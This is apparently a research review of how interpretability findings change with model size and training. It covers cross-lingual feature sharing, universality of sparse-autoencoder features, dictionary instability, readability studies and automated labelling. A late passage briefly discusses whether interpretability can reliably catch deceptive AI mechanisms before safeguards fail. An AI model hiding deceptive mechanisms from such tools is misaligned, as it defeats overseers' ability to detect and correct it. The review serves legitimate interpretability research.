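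| Layer (of 62) | Inactive on English paraphrase | Inactive on Serbian, Latin letters | Inactive on Serbian, Cyrillic letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The two Serbian versions contain the same words, so differences in meaning can't explain the gap between them. Karne attributes it to training data, because Serbian accounts for only about 0.2% of web pages and appears less often in Cyrillic than in Latin letters. He didn't have Gemma's training data, so this is an inference. The 1-billion- and 12-billion-parameter models also had more trouble with Cyrillic, and the gap grew in later layers.

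Data also affects how a model divides words into tokens. Harrasse and colleagues gave all their models a tokenizer built from equal amounts of each language, but it still often split Arabic words into small fragments. The first few layers had to reassemble the words before the model could represent their meaning. This leaves less of the network for processing shared between languages, which could matter more in a model with few layers.

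### The effect of training time

A model can come to share more between languages during training, while its size stays fixed. Gidi and colleagues examined the 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM model at eight points between 1,000 and 300,000 training steps. Over that period, the maps of which attention heads were important tended to become more similar across languages. For some pairs of languages, the similarity rose sharply and then levelled off, while for others it rose more slowly.

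Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) found a similar change in individual latents in *Crosscoding Through Time*. Separate sparse autoencoders for an early and a late version of a model would have different dictionaries, with no simple way to match their latents. A crosscoder solves this by learning one dictionary for several versions at once. Each latent has one activation shared by all versions but a separate direction in each, so researchers can follow it through training.

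They estimated how much removing each latent would harm verb agreement in each version, and then computed

relative effect = |effect in the later version| / (|effect in the earlier version| + |effect in the later version|)

A latent whose removal has an effect of 0.1 early in training and 0.3 later scores 0.75, which means it has become more important. The researchers applied this score to versions of BLOOM with about 1 billion parameters, trained on between 550 million and 341 billion tokens. They report that more universal features gradually replaced language-specific ones. This conclusion rests partly on people's descriptions of the most important latents, and the crosscoder covered only the middle of the network.

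Both studies found that longer training can increase sharing between languages without extra parameters, which may also explain the difference between Claude 3.5 Haiku and the smaller model. Both used BLOOM, however, and other model families may develop differently. In OLMo-2-1B, circuits became less consistent across prompts for the same task during training, though this concerns reuse across inputs rather than languages.

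### Why heads and latents may give different answers

The evidence that sharing increases with model size comes mostly from latents, and the mixed results come from attention heads. These methods measure different parts of a model. Gidi and colleagues patched only attention heads, so their scores leave out any sharing inside the MLP blocks. The transcoder replaces the MLP blocks with latents but keeps the model's original attention patterns fixed, so it doesn't show why a head attends to a particular token. In the circuit for the opposite of "small", one crucial step appears to work by changing where heads attend, which Lindsey and colleagues say their method can't detect.

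Attention heads are also much coarser units than latents. A small model with few heads may already use the same ones to carry information from subject to verb in Spanish, Russian and Hindi, in which case the sharing of heads can't increase much. It could still represent many ideas with a different latent in each language, and merge those latents only as it grows or trains for longer.

The two tests also used different texts. Gidi and colleagues kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, so a model's failures in a language didn't lower its score. Anthropic's overlap test used whole paragraphs, where a model that understands one language poorly would probably share fewer latents between languages. Some of the apparent effect of size on latents could therefore be an effect of capability, which the test on heads was designed to exclude.

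The two tests also measure different kinds of sharing. Translated paragraphs have nearly the same meaning, so in principle a model could represent most of their content with the same latents. Less of the processing for grammar can be shared. For example, Chinese verbs don't change with the subject, so even a very large model doesn't need its Spanish agreement circuits to produce them.

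## Whether separately trained models learn the same features

Universality is the degree to which separately trained models learn the same features, unlike sharing between languages, which happens inside one model. Universality determines how far work on small models carries over to large ones.

Early studies compared individual neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) correlated neurons' activations across GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points and found that only a small share of neurons recurred. But superposition can spread one feature over many neurons, so the models could have had the same features without matching neurons. Later studies have therefore compared latents from sparse autoencoders.

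### Pairing latents between two models

The latents in a dictionary come in no particular order, and the two models' residual streams may have different widths, so researchers can't compare the latents' directions number by number. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, dealt with this by pairing latents according to when they are active. They ran the same text through both models and, for every latent in one dictionary and every latent in the other, computed

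r = cov(a, b) / (σ_a σ_b)

where a and b are the two latents' activations on each token. Each latent's partner was the one with the highest r. The researchers then dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose most active tokens had no word in common, and pairs in which several latents had the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained.

They then used two scores to test whether the paired latents were arranged in the same way in both models. SVCCA (singular value canonical correlation analysis) finds weighted combinations of each model's dimensions that rise and fall together across the paired latents, and averages their correlations. RSA (representational similarity analysis), which is stricter, measures the distances between all the latents within each model and correlates the two sets of distances.

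| Models | Layers | SVCCA | RSA | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 2B, base and chat versions | 12 and 12 | 0.84 | 0.25 | about 50% |
| Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B | 11 and 21 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 10–30% |
| Llama 3 8B (chat) and Llama 3.1 8B | 25 and 25 | 0.30 | not reported | 7% |

With random pairs, the two Gemma comparisons scored below 0.01 on both measures, so the actual similarity is well above chance. SVCCA scores were higher than RSA scores, which means that a flexible transformation can line up the two sets of latents fairly well, but the distances between latents agree only weakly. You et al. found something similar for whole representations, where items had similar neighbours across models but the distances between items matched much less.

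Latents for related concepts were also arranged similarly across models. Between a middle layer of Pythia-70M and one of Pythia-160M, SVCCA ranged from 0.50 for latents about nature to 0.83 for latents about emotions. The chance baseline, measured by shuffling the pairs, depends on the size of the group. It was 0.05 for the 228 latents about time and 0.15 for the 24 about emotions.

These scores cover only the latents that passed the filters, and they are sensitive to the filtering. In one comparison of Pythia layers, dropping latents that shared a partner raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35. The Gemma comparisons used only 22,500 tokens. A latent that is active once in 10,000 tokens would be active about twice in that sample, too few times to match it reliably, so these comparisons provide little evidence about rare features.

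### Does the match improve with size?

The comparisons by Lan and colleagues can't show whether models match better when both are larger or when they are closer in size. The two Llama models scored lowest, even though they are the largest pair and have the same number of parameters. But the researchers compared them at a late layer, and late layers scored lower in the other families too. The two Llama dictionaries also had different designs, and one was twice as large as the other. The base and chat versions of Gemma matched best, unsurprisingly, since one began as a copy of the other.

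A fair test would compare models of several sizes from one family, using dictionaries trained in the same way and layers at the same relative depth. For each size, it would also need baseline scores for random pairs and for two dictionaries trained on the same model.

### One dictionary for four models

Researchers can train one dictionary for several models at once instead of matching separate dictionaries. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this for four base models from different developers: Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. The models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers cut the text into short stretches, each ending where all four models end a token, and recorded each model's activations at those points.

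Every model has its own encoder and decoder, but latent number 500, for example, is meant to represent the same thing in all of them. The dictionary has 32,768 latents, of which 128 are active at a time. During half of training, the four models choose them jointly, by the total

vote for latent j = Σ a_mj / ‖a_m‖, over the four models m

where a_mj is the activation that model m's encoder gives latent j, and ‖a_m‖ is the overall size of that model's activations. Without this division, Gemma accounted for 93% of the vote in one test, because its activations are so much larger. During the other half of training, one randomly chosen model selects the latents for all four. This prepares the dictionary for use with a single model.

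When each model chose its own latents, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in activations on average, compared with 83.1% for dictionaries trained separately for each model. On an average piece of text, all four models independently chose the same 59 latents out of 128. Those 59 alone explained 72.5% of the variance.

Some of this agreement comes from the training objective, which rewards reconstructing each model's activations from the other models' latents. When the researchers removed that reward in an earlier version, the typical correlation between two models' activations on the same latent fell from 0.87 to 0.70, while reconstruction of each model's own activations hardly changed. Even without the reward, the models had to use the same latents on every training example. The experiment therefore shows that one set of latents can describe all four models well, but not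 that each model would yield this set if studied alone.

Adding a new model is a harder test, because the existing latents are fixed. Ognev and colleagues trained dictionaries on three of the models and then fitted an encoder and decoder for the fourth. The new model's reconstructions were on average 98% as good as those from its own dictionary. The figure was 97% for Qwen3.5 2B, which uses a different kind of attention in three-quarters of its blocks. The new encoder was still trained to match the latents selected for the other models, so this isn't independent discovery either.

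Matching latents also had only partly similar effects. Activating the same latent could push all four models towards the same concept, but scores for how the latents related to the models' inputs and outputs had average correlations between models of only 0.52 for inputs and 0.48 for outputs. All the models had about 1 to 2 billion parameters, so the study provides no evidence about whether larger models would fit a shared dictionary better.

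### Dictionaries for the same model also disagree

A dictionary depends on its training run as well as on the language model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched latents between the two dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

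In dictionaries of about 32,000 latents for Pythia-160M, only 42% of the latents were shared. In dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Few of these matches can be due to chance, because two random directions in hundreds of dimensions almost never have a cosine similarity near 0.7. Adding more runs increased the share of matched latents slowly. With nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no match in the other eight.

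Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest latent in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words. So even when a latent has a clear meaning, another researcher studying the same model might not find it.

This instability limits how much universality researchers can measure by matching separate dictionaries. If two dictionaries for one model share 42% of their latents, then two different models with identical features would be expected to score no higher under the same rule. As a rough guide, if instability affects all features equally,

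measured share ≈ true share × share recovered in a second run

Suppose two models really have half of their features in common. The measured share would be 21% at the recovery rate for Pythia-160M and 15% at the rate for Llama 3 8B. Universality would seem lower in the larger model even though the true share was the same.

The lower figure for Llama doesn't establish that larger models have less stable dictionaries, because Paulo and Belrose also found that larger dictionaries agree less even when the language model stays the same. Researchers usually give larger models larger dictionaries, so any effect of model size tends to occur together with the effect of dictionary size.

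Lan and colleagues ran into this limit when they trained two dictionaries on Pythia-70M from different starting weights. The dictionaries had an average SVCCA of only 0.38 at matching layers, well below the 0.70 between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Both Pythia dictionaries came from the same model, so their lower score can't reflect a difference between models. They had trained the Pythia dictionaries on 100 million tokens, and 2–4% of pairs survived the filters, compared with 20–30% for published dictionaries trained on about 8 billion tokens.

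Comparisons within the original Gemma Scope collection could err in the opposite direction, making some layers or models look more alike than independently trained dictionaries would. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in the collection started from the same random seed.

### Replies to the instability result

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the disagreement depends on how researchers train the dictionary, and that high consistency is achievable. They reported a score of 0.80 between runs on Pythia-160M, the model on which Paulo and Belrose had found 42%. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because the 0.80 is the average cosine similarity of all matched pairs, including poor matches, whereas the 42% is the share of pairs above a strict cut-off. Song and colleagues also used a dictionary half the size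 of Paulo and Belrose's and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency.

They also offer a mathematical argument. If every activation is an exact sum of k dictionary directions, no two such sums give the same activation, and the data cover enough combinations, only one dictionary fits, apart from the order and scale of its entries. Real dictionaries don't meet the first condition because their reconstructions always contain some error.

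Dictionaries from different runs can also agree poorly even when each one is accurate. Song and colleagues trained dictionaries with 160 latents on an artificial dataset with 80 true features. The latents that best matched the true features had an average similarity to them of 0.95, but two dictionaries matched each other at only 0.77. When there are more latents than features, each run can represent the same features in a slightly different way.

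In Pythia-160M, they found that the average similarity between runs was 0.96 for the most frequently active latents and 0.51 for the rarest. If larger models mainly add rare features, as the specialisation view predicts, then current dictionaries are least reliable at recovering the features that larger models add.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked whether unstable latents matter. They trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. They then removed random latents from each group, taking four times as many unstable ones because those were active less often. Removing stable latents still harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much more. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents mentioned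 word fragments far more often, while stable latents more often represented phrases or broader meanings.

The unstable latents changed individually from run to run, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space, so they were not random noise. The researchers reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in one plane. Those 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, while the other 80 reappeared almost every time. Many different sets of directions can describe the same plane, and each run learned a different set. For features like these, comparing whole regions would be fairer than counting matching latents.

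Training on more tokens reduces the disagreement but may not remove it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. Strict matches rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, even though the dictionary trained on the fewest tokens already reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference. A good reconstruction score therefore does not guarantee reproducible latents. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

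In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, an older type of dictionary, which penalises total activity instead of fixing the number of active latents, was much more stable. Just 0.3% of its latents were unstable, but it explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the main type at similar sparsity. Together, the replies suggest that matching separate dictionaries understates universality for common, influential features, but whether rare features are universal remains unclear.

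### Same function, same algorithm or same location

Even if two models have matching features, they may use them differently, so researchers also compare circuits. Two circuits have the same function if they do the same job, such as deciding which of two numbers is larger. They use the same algorithm if they do that job in the same steps. For example, one model might compare the tens digits and then the units, while another uses a different algorithm, representing both numbers as positions on a scale and comparing those. Two circuits have the same location if their parts are at similar depths in both models.

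The feature studies mostly stop short of all three. Only SharedSAE tested effects on output, and it found partial agreement on function.

*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (2026) compared how models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters decide which of two numbers is larger. In the Qwen family, the circuits were very similar across sizes, with a few attention heads writing the relevant signal. In other families, the information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components. Models from different families can therefore perform the same function in different places. They may also use different algorithms, but these findings don't prove it, since a model could carry out the same steps in other places.

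The similarity within Qwen fits what Tigges and colleagues found in Pythia, where most sizes solved the name task in much the same way. Models in each family share much of their design and training, so a circuit found in a small member is a reasonable guide to a larger one. The differences between families suggest that models of this size don't all learn the same solution just because they become good at a task.

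Comparing training runs that use different random seeds is more controlled. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied nine training runs of Pythia at each of four sizes: 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. He looked for 1-back heads, which attend to the token immediately before the current one. Induction circuits rely on these heads. He scored each head by the average share of its attention that went to the previous token in ordinary English stories, and he followed the highest-scoring head in each model through 16 points in training.

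In models of every size, strong 1-back heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. In the larger models, they appeared slightly earlier, strengthened faster and reached higher scores. Their location was less predictable than their timing. In the smallest model, which has six layers, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

This experiment compares pairs of models by size. The scores' paths through training had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes, and the correlation rose when either model was larger. But almost any two curves that start low and climb at about the same time will correlate strongly, so the correlation has little room to rise with size. Larger models' peak scores may also be higher partly because these models have more heads. The largest has 384 and the smallest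 has 24, so the largest model's best heads would tend to score higher even if individual heads were no more specialised.

Trott measured where the heads attend but did not remove them to test their effect on the model. The results therefore show that the same behaviour develops on a similar schedule, at somewhat different depths. They do not show that the heads have the same function in each model, or that the surrounding circuits use the same algorithm.

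## What the trends predict for interpreting future models

More reuse does not by itself make a model easier to interpret. The effort also depends on how many features the model has, how many parts each behaviour uses, how far a finding transfers to other behaviours or models, how easily people can tell what a part does, and how much labour is available. These factors can change separately, so a larger model might have clearer features than a smaller one and still take longer to understand because it has many more of them.

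### When reuse saves work

Suppose a model has B behaviours that each use k parts, and a fraction s of those parts comes from a common pool. Every other part serves only one behaviour. Once researchers have studied the pool, the number of parts left to study is

B × k × (1 − s)

A small model with 1,000 behaviours of 100 parts each, half of them from the shared pool, would have 50,000 parts specific to one behaviour. A larger model with 10,000 behaviours, also of 100 parts each, and 80% of its parts from the pool would have 200,000, so the work of interpreting it would be four times as great despite the higher reuse. To keep the work level when the number of behaviours grows tenfold, the specific fraction must fall tenfold, from 50% to 5%. At 99% reuse, the larger model would have only 10,000 specific parts and would take less work to interpret than the smaller one.

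This assumes that each pooled part needs to be studied only once. But *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Suppose that checking what a known part does in another behaviour takes a tenth as much work as studying a new part. The table counts the study of one new part as one unit of work and leaves out the initial study of the pool.

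| Behaviours | Share from the pool | Specific parts | Work on checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 50,000 | 5,000 | 55,000 |
| 10,000 | 80% | 200,000 | 80,000 | 280,000 |
| 10,000 | 95% | 50,000 | 95,000 | 145,000 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 10,000 | 99,000 | 109,000 |

On these figures, the larger model takes more work than the smaller one no matter how much it reuses. Even if every part came from the pool, checking them would take 100,000 units, almost twice the smaller model's total. If a check took only a hundredth as much work as a new part, the larger model at 99% reuse would need 19,900 units, less than the smaller model's 50,500. So the benefit of reuse depends heavily on how well findings transfer.

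Doubling the number of parts per behaviour also doubles the total number of parts. In Pythia, circuits grew much more slowly than the models did, so the growing number of behaviours may be the bigger problem.

Whether a larger model is easier to interpret also depends on the goal. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, an online essay, argues that understanding a model completely, down to its neurons, is neither likely nor desirable. Someone who wants to explain one known behaviour has 50 new parts to study in the small model but 20 in the larger one, so reuse makes this job easier even though a complete account becomes harder. Looking for a dangerous behaviour that nobody has noticed is closer to giving a complete account, because the relevant parts could be anywhere in the model.

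### The valley of confused abstractions

The best-known forecast of how interpretability changes with capability comes from Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described it in a 2019 post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), which he stressed was his interpretation of Olah's views. In this account, very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on muddled versions instead. Models then become easier to understand as they gain the capacity for crisp concepts, until they reach roughly human-level performance. Beyond that, their concepts stay crisp but become alien to people, so the models become harder to understand again.

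Olah's evidence was that InceptionV1, a more capable image model, had clearer concepts than the older AlexNet. Olah also expected a full description of a network to be possible but enormous, perhaps as long as the code of the Linux kernel. The curve therefore describes how clear each concept is, and the total work of understanding a model could increase even as its concepts became clearer. Hubinger doubted that the final fall was inevitable, because readability might level off or keep rising if AI systems helped people read models.

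The dip in the middle is the "valley of confused abstractions". A later post, *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, calls the diagram a vague intuition that seemed to be about image models, and asks whether it holds for language models. One suggestion in the comments was that GPT-style models may never leave the valley. Another was to plot how much total capability people can understand. By that measure, a tiny transformer scores low even if researchers understand nearly all of it, because it can do little.

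Other forecasts concern what researchers will achieve with their tools. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in a 2025 essay that understanding how models work is of overriding importance. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, report that the essay was optimistic about reaching an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. They disagree, and argue that years of effort have failed to give insight into how AI systems behave because the field rests on a mistaken assumption.

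Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, takes a narrower position in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, written in a personal capacity. Nanda once thought interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards for powerful systems, but now argues against depending on it for that. Hendrycks and Hiscott also report that Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was deprioritising mechanistic interpretability. It continued some work in the area and released the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries later that year. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) writes that the field still meets widespread scepticism despite rapid technical progress and a growing list of successes.

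These positions are more compatible than they sound, because a tool could reveal a lot about a model, as Amodei hopes, and still miss the one deceptive mechanism that a safeguard has to catch.

### Can people read larger models more easily?

Researchers can partly test Olah's curve by asking people to interpret the parts of different models. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, did this with nine image models of 6.8 to 89 million parameters. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that did so weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. The researchers collected more than 130,000 answers on 767 units.

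People scored about 80% on every model when the examples were natural images, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither larger models nor larger training sets improved scores, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest. Scores also fell sharply on new images with less extreme activations, so the 80% overstates how well people understood the units.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this test. They repeated it on two of the models, ResNet-50 and a larger vision transformer, but replaced the strongly activating examples with images of middling activation, which contain almost no information about the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on the vision transformer because the weakly activating examples let them rule out one of the answers. Raw scores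 therefore can't be compared across models. After correction, the vision transformer moves ahead of ResNet-50. This weakens the 2023 result but doesn't show that size helps, because the two models also differ in design.

Colin and colleagues then tested six vision transformers differently, using features from sparse autoencoders. Participants saw where a feature was active in several images, then either clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image or described the feature in words. Four of the models were foundation models, trained for general use rather than for one set of labels. On a scale where chance is 50, these scored 71 to 80 on the clicking task, while a conventionally trained model of the same size scored 86.

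The study provides little evidence about a trend with size, because only one pair, the two conventional models, differed mainly in size. The larger model scored 86 on location and the smaller 80, but descriptions of their features matched the images equally well.

Colin and colleagues conclude that readability is unrelated to performance. But they tested only six models, too few for even a fairly strong correlation to be statistically significant. Their estimated correlations for image classification and segmentation were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, so a trade-off remains possible. The clearest result is that features active in a small area of an image were easier to read. DINOv3, whose training encourages such features, scored about nine points higher on location than DINOv2, so training can change readability even when model size barely changes.

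Colin and colleagues speculate that some foundation models rely on "superhuman" features that work well but make little sense to people. That would resemble the far end of Olah's curve. But diffuse features are hard to point to even when they represent something ordinary, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Clear neurons become more numerous but rarer

The best evidence on size comes from a study of neurons that recur in separate models. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, ran the same 10 million or so tokens through pairs of language models of similar size. They called two neurons a match if each was the other's closest counterpart, judged by how their activations rose and fell together. These shared "Rosetta neurons" followed a power law:

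number of shared neurons = c × (total neurons)^α

The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. The models ranged from roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, or from 40,000 to 2 million neurons. Over that range, the total number of neurons grows 50-fold, while the formula gives a 7- to 15-fold increase in shared neurons, so the shared fraction falls to between a seventh and a third of its starting value. Vision models of up to 5 billion parameters followed a similar pattern. Untrained networks had few matches and no trend, so the increase is not explained by having more neurons to choose from.

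The shared neurons also became easier to interpret as models grew. For each neuron in Pythia, the researchers measured whether its effect on the output was concentrated on a few tokens or spread over many. Concentration rose with model size for shared neurons and stayed near zero for the rest. In vision models, they asked GPT-5.4 whether the images that most activated a neuron had a single feature in common. The proportion of neurons with a common feature rose with model size among shared neurons and fell among the others. Both measures are proxies for human understanding, since no people interpreted the neurons.

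Shared neurons also became more specialised. In larger Pythia models, a higher proportion of these neurons' strongest activations came from computer code and mathematics, even though every model had the same training data. One shared neuron in Pythia-6.9B identified JavaScript functions in a mixed collection almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98. Another neuron that was active on JavaScript but had no match in the other model scored 0.09.

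Dravid and colleagues explain the trend as a limited budget. Suppose the r-th most important feature is worth r^−β to the network, with β above 1, and let s_r measure how cleanly one neuron isolates it. The network has N neurons and maximises

Σ r^−β × log(1 + s_r), where the s_r add up to at most κN

Here κ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up an already clear feature brings less and less benefit. At the best allocation,

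s_r = (r₀ / r)^β − 1 for features ranked above r₀, and 0 for the others

The cut-off r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β). If β is 1.6, ten times as many neurons give about 4.2 times as many clear features. The features that were already clear become clearer, while most of the new neurons hold mixtures. The observed exponents correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2.

This supports part of Olah's curve. Greater capacity does bring crisper concepts, but only in a shrinking fraction of neurons. The number of clear neurons rises with size while their share falls, so whether readability rises or falls depends on which of the two the vertical axis measures. A sparse autoencoder may still be able to separate the features in the mixed neurons, but they leave it more work to do.

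### Building readability into the model

Developers can train models to have readable parts instead of hoping that such parts emerge. Guide Labs did this with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built the model around a library of about 33,700 named concepts, which another model had used to label the training text.

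Just before the output, a concept module rewrites the transformer's final activation as a sum of named concepts, unnamed concepts that the model learns for itself, and a remainder. Each token's score is then an exact sum of three contributions:

logit = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The researchers trained smaller models across three orders of magnitude of compute, both with this design and with ordinary next-token prediction. In both cases, four measures improved with compute: the module detected the labelled concepts more accurately, the named and unnamed parts overlapped less, more of the output passed through the module, and each concept's direction pointed more clearly towards related words.

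These measures are narrower than the word "interpretability" suggests. The share of the output that passes through the module is

(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |remainder|)

If named concepts contribute 1 unit to a token's score, unnamed concepts 8 and the remainder 1, then concepts together account for 90% of the score, even though people have names for only a tenth of it. That share was 87.6% for Steerling-8B, which has three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones. The measures also cover only the last step, so they show which concepts pushed the model towards a word, but not how the earlier layers computed those concepts. A model could do a long calculation that people can't read and then express the result in readable concepts.

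The concept library stayed the same size at every scale, which makes models easy to compare. But a larger model presumably contains more knowledge, and a fixed-size library cannot show whether the number of named concepts grows as fast as that knowledge.

People did test the names themselves. Given only the words most associated with a concept, participants found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases and noise in 17%. In a blind comparison, they rated the library's automatically written names 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. This shows that the names are sensible. It does not show that they help anyone anticipate what the model will do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes a measure for that:

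explanation utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

If people correctly predict a model's answers 60% of the time without an explanation and 75% of the time with one, the explanation's utility is 15 percentage points. None of Steerling's four measures tests for this improvement.

The trends with compute are also less secure than the headline suggests. Fits against compute explained 49% to 75% of the variation among the small models. Extrapolating from compute alone predicted an overlap between named and unnamed concepts of 2.16 for Steerling-8B, while a formula that treated parameters and training tokens separately predicted 0.62. The actual value was 1.55, and lower is better. Steerling-8B also went through an extra training stage with a modified penalty on this overlap, so it is an imperfect test of either prediction.

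During the main training run, the overlap rose sharply in the final third. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to a schedule that hid too much of the text from the model and to the gradual withdrawal of correct concept labels. The problem had not appeared in their small-scale tests. The model also responded poorly to steering, and about a third of the concepts they tested never activated at any strength. Further training improved steering, but the earlier failures show that naming a direction after a concept doesn't guarantee that it can be used to control the model.

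The concept module appears to reduce capability only modestly. In the small models, adding it changed the scaling exponents only slightly. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, scored between 48.2% and 67.3%. After training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 27.9% to 55.4% for five such models. There is no 8-billion-parameter version without the module, so these comparisons can't isolate the module's effect.

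### The price of readable circuits

The weight-sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues trained at OpenAI go further, because people can follow the computation itself. In one model, a circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers used this explanation to predict, before seeing it happen, that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model fail. The model did fail on such lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

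Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same capability. Gao and colleagues therefore suggest using them to study simpler systems, perhaps up to the level of GPT-3, or to imitate a larger model on a narrow subject such as deception. As a first step, they trained sparse models alongside an ordinary four-layer model, with learned translations between the two sets of activations. Changing a readable part of the sparse model shifted the ordinary model's answer in the expected direction, strongly in one test and more weakly in another.

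Circuits for harder tasks were also harder to read, even in these models. The main parts of the circuit for closing a quotation had 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit used 9 of them. The main parts of the bracket circuit had 283 connections, and parts that the researchers left out of their description had another 1,217. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

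A less drastic constraint may have smaller downsides. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model that limits how many neurons are active at once. It scored 0.866 on an automated test of whether descriptions of 100 neurons were accurate, where guessing scores 0.5. That was 43% higher than the score of an ordinary model with the same loss, which implies the ordinary model scored about 0.61. The test covers single neurons, so it gives little evidence about whether circuits become easier to follow.

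### How much of the work can AI do?

Tracing circuits by hand is slow. Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day on each of three circuits. They had picked circuits that seemed simple, in models designed to be readable. At that rate, 10,000 behaviours would take one person about 45 years, or 45 people one year. A large developer could afford that, but circuits in ordinary models are much bigger, and many behaviours are far more complex than closing a bracket.

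Automation is most advanced for labelling individual features. Language models write the labels, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes how researchers check them. A model uses each label to predict where else the feature will be active, and the accuracy of those predictions is the feature's score. OpenAI introduced this approach in 2023 using GPT-4. EleutherAI, a research group, later cut the cost about 150-fold with Delphi, a system that uses a simpler prediction test and open models.

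Automatic labels are useful only if they are accurate. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) applied a describe-then-predict test to samples of 1,000 features from several kinds of dictionary, with a Claude Sonnet model as judge. Only 19% to 21% passed. A feature can fail because it is hard to understand, because the description is poor or because the test is strict, so the result doesn't show that four-fifths of features are unreadable. But if the same rate applied to the toy account, automatic labelling would leave 160,000 of the larger model's 200,000 specific parts for other methods, and 40,000 of the smaller model's 50,000. The larger model would therefore have a bigger backlog even if labour became 150 times cheaper.

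The scores are also a poor guide to trends. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), choices in the labelling process account for most of the variation in them. If a study used a stronger labelling model on its larger networks, readability could appear to rise with size when only the labeller had improved. To measure the effect of size, researchers would need to use the same labeller, prompts and text sample for every network.

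Besides labelling features, an automated researcher would have to work out how they combine, test its explanation by changing the model, and notice when the explanation is wrong. Gao and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle is a lack of good units for expressing explanations, and that sparse circuits could provide them. If so, better methods and automation would make each other more useful, whereas a more capable AI system working with poorly defined features might mostly produce confused explanations faster.

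### Forecasts and their range

Each forecast below depends on a trend continuing, and the last column gives the range in which researchers have observed it.

| If this continues | Then expect | Tested range |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models need larger dictionaries | A full list of features takes more work to build and check | Open models up to 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4 |
| Models in one family solve a task in similar ways | A circuit found in a small model remains a useful guide to its larger relatives | Mainly 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on simple tasks |
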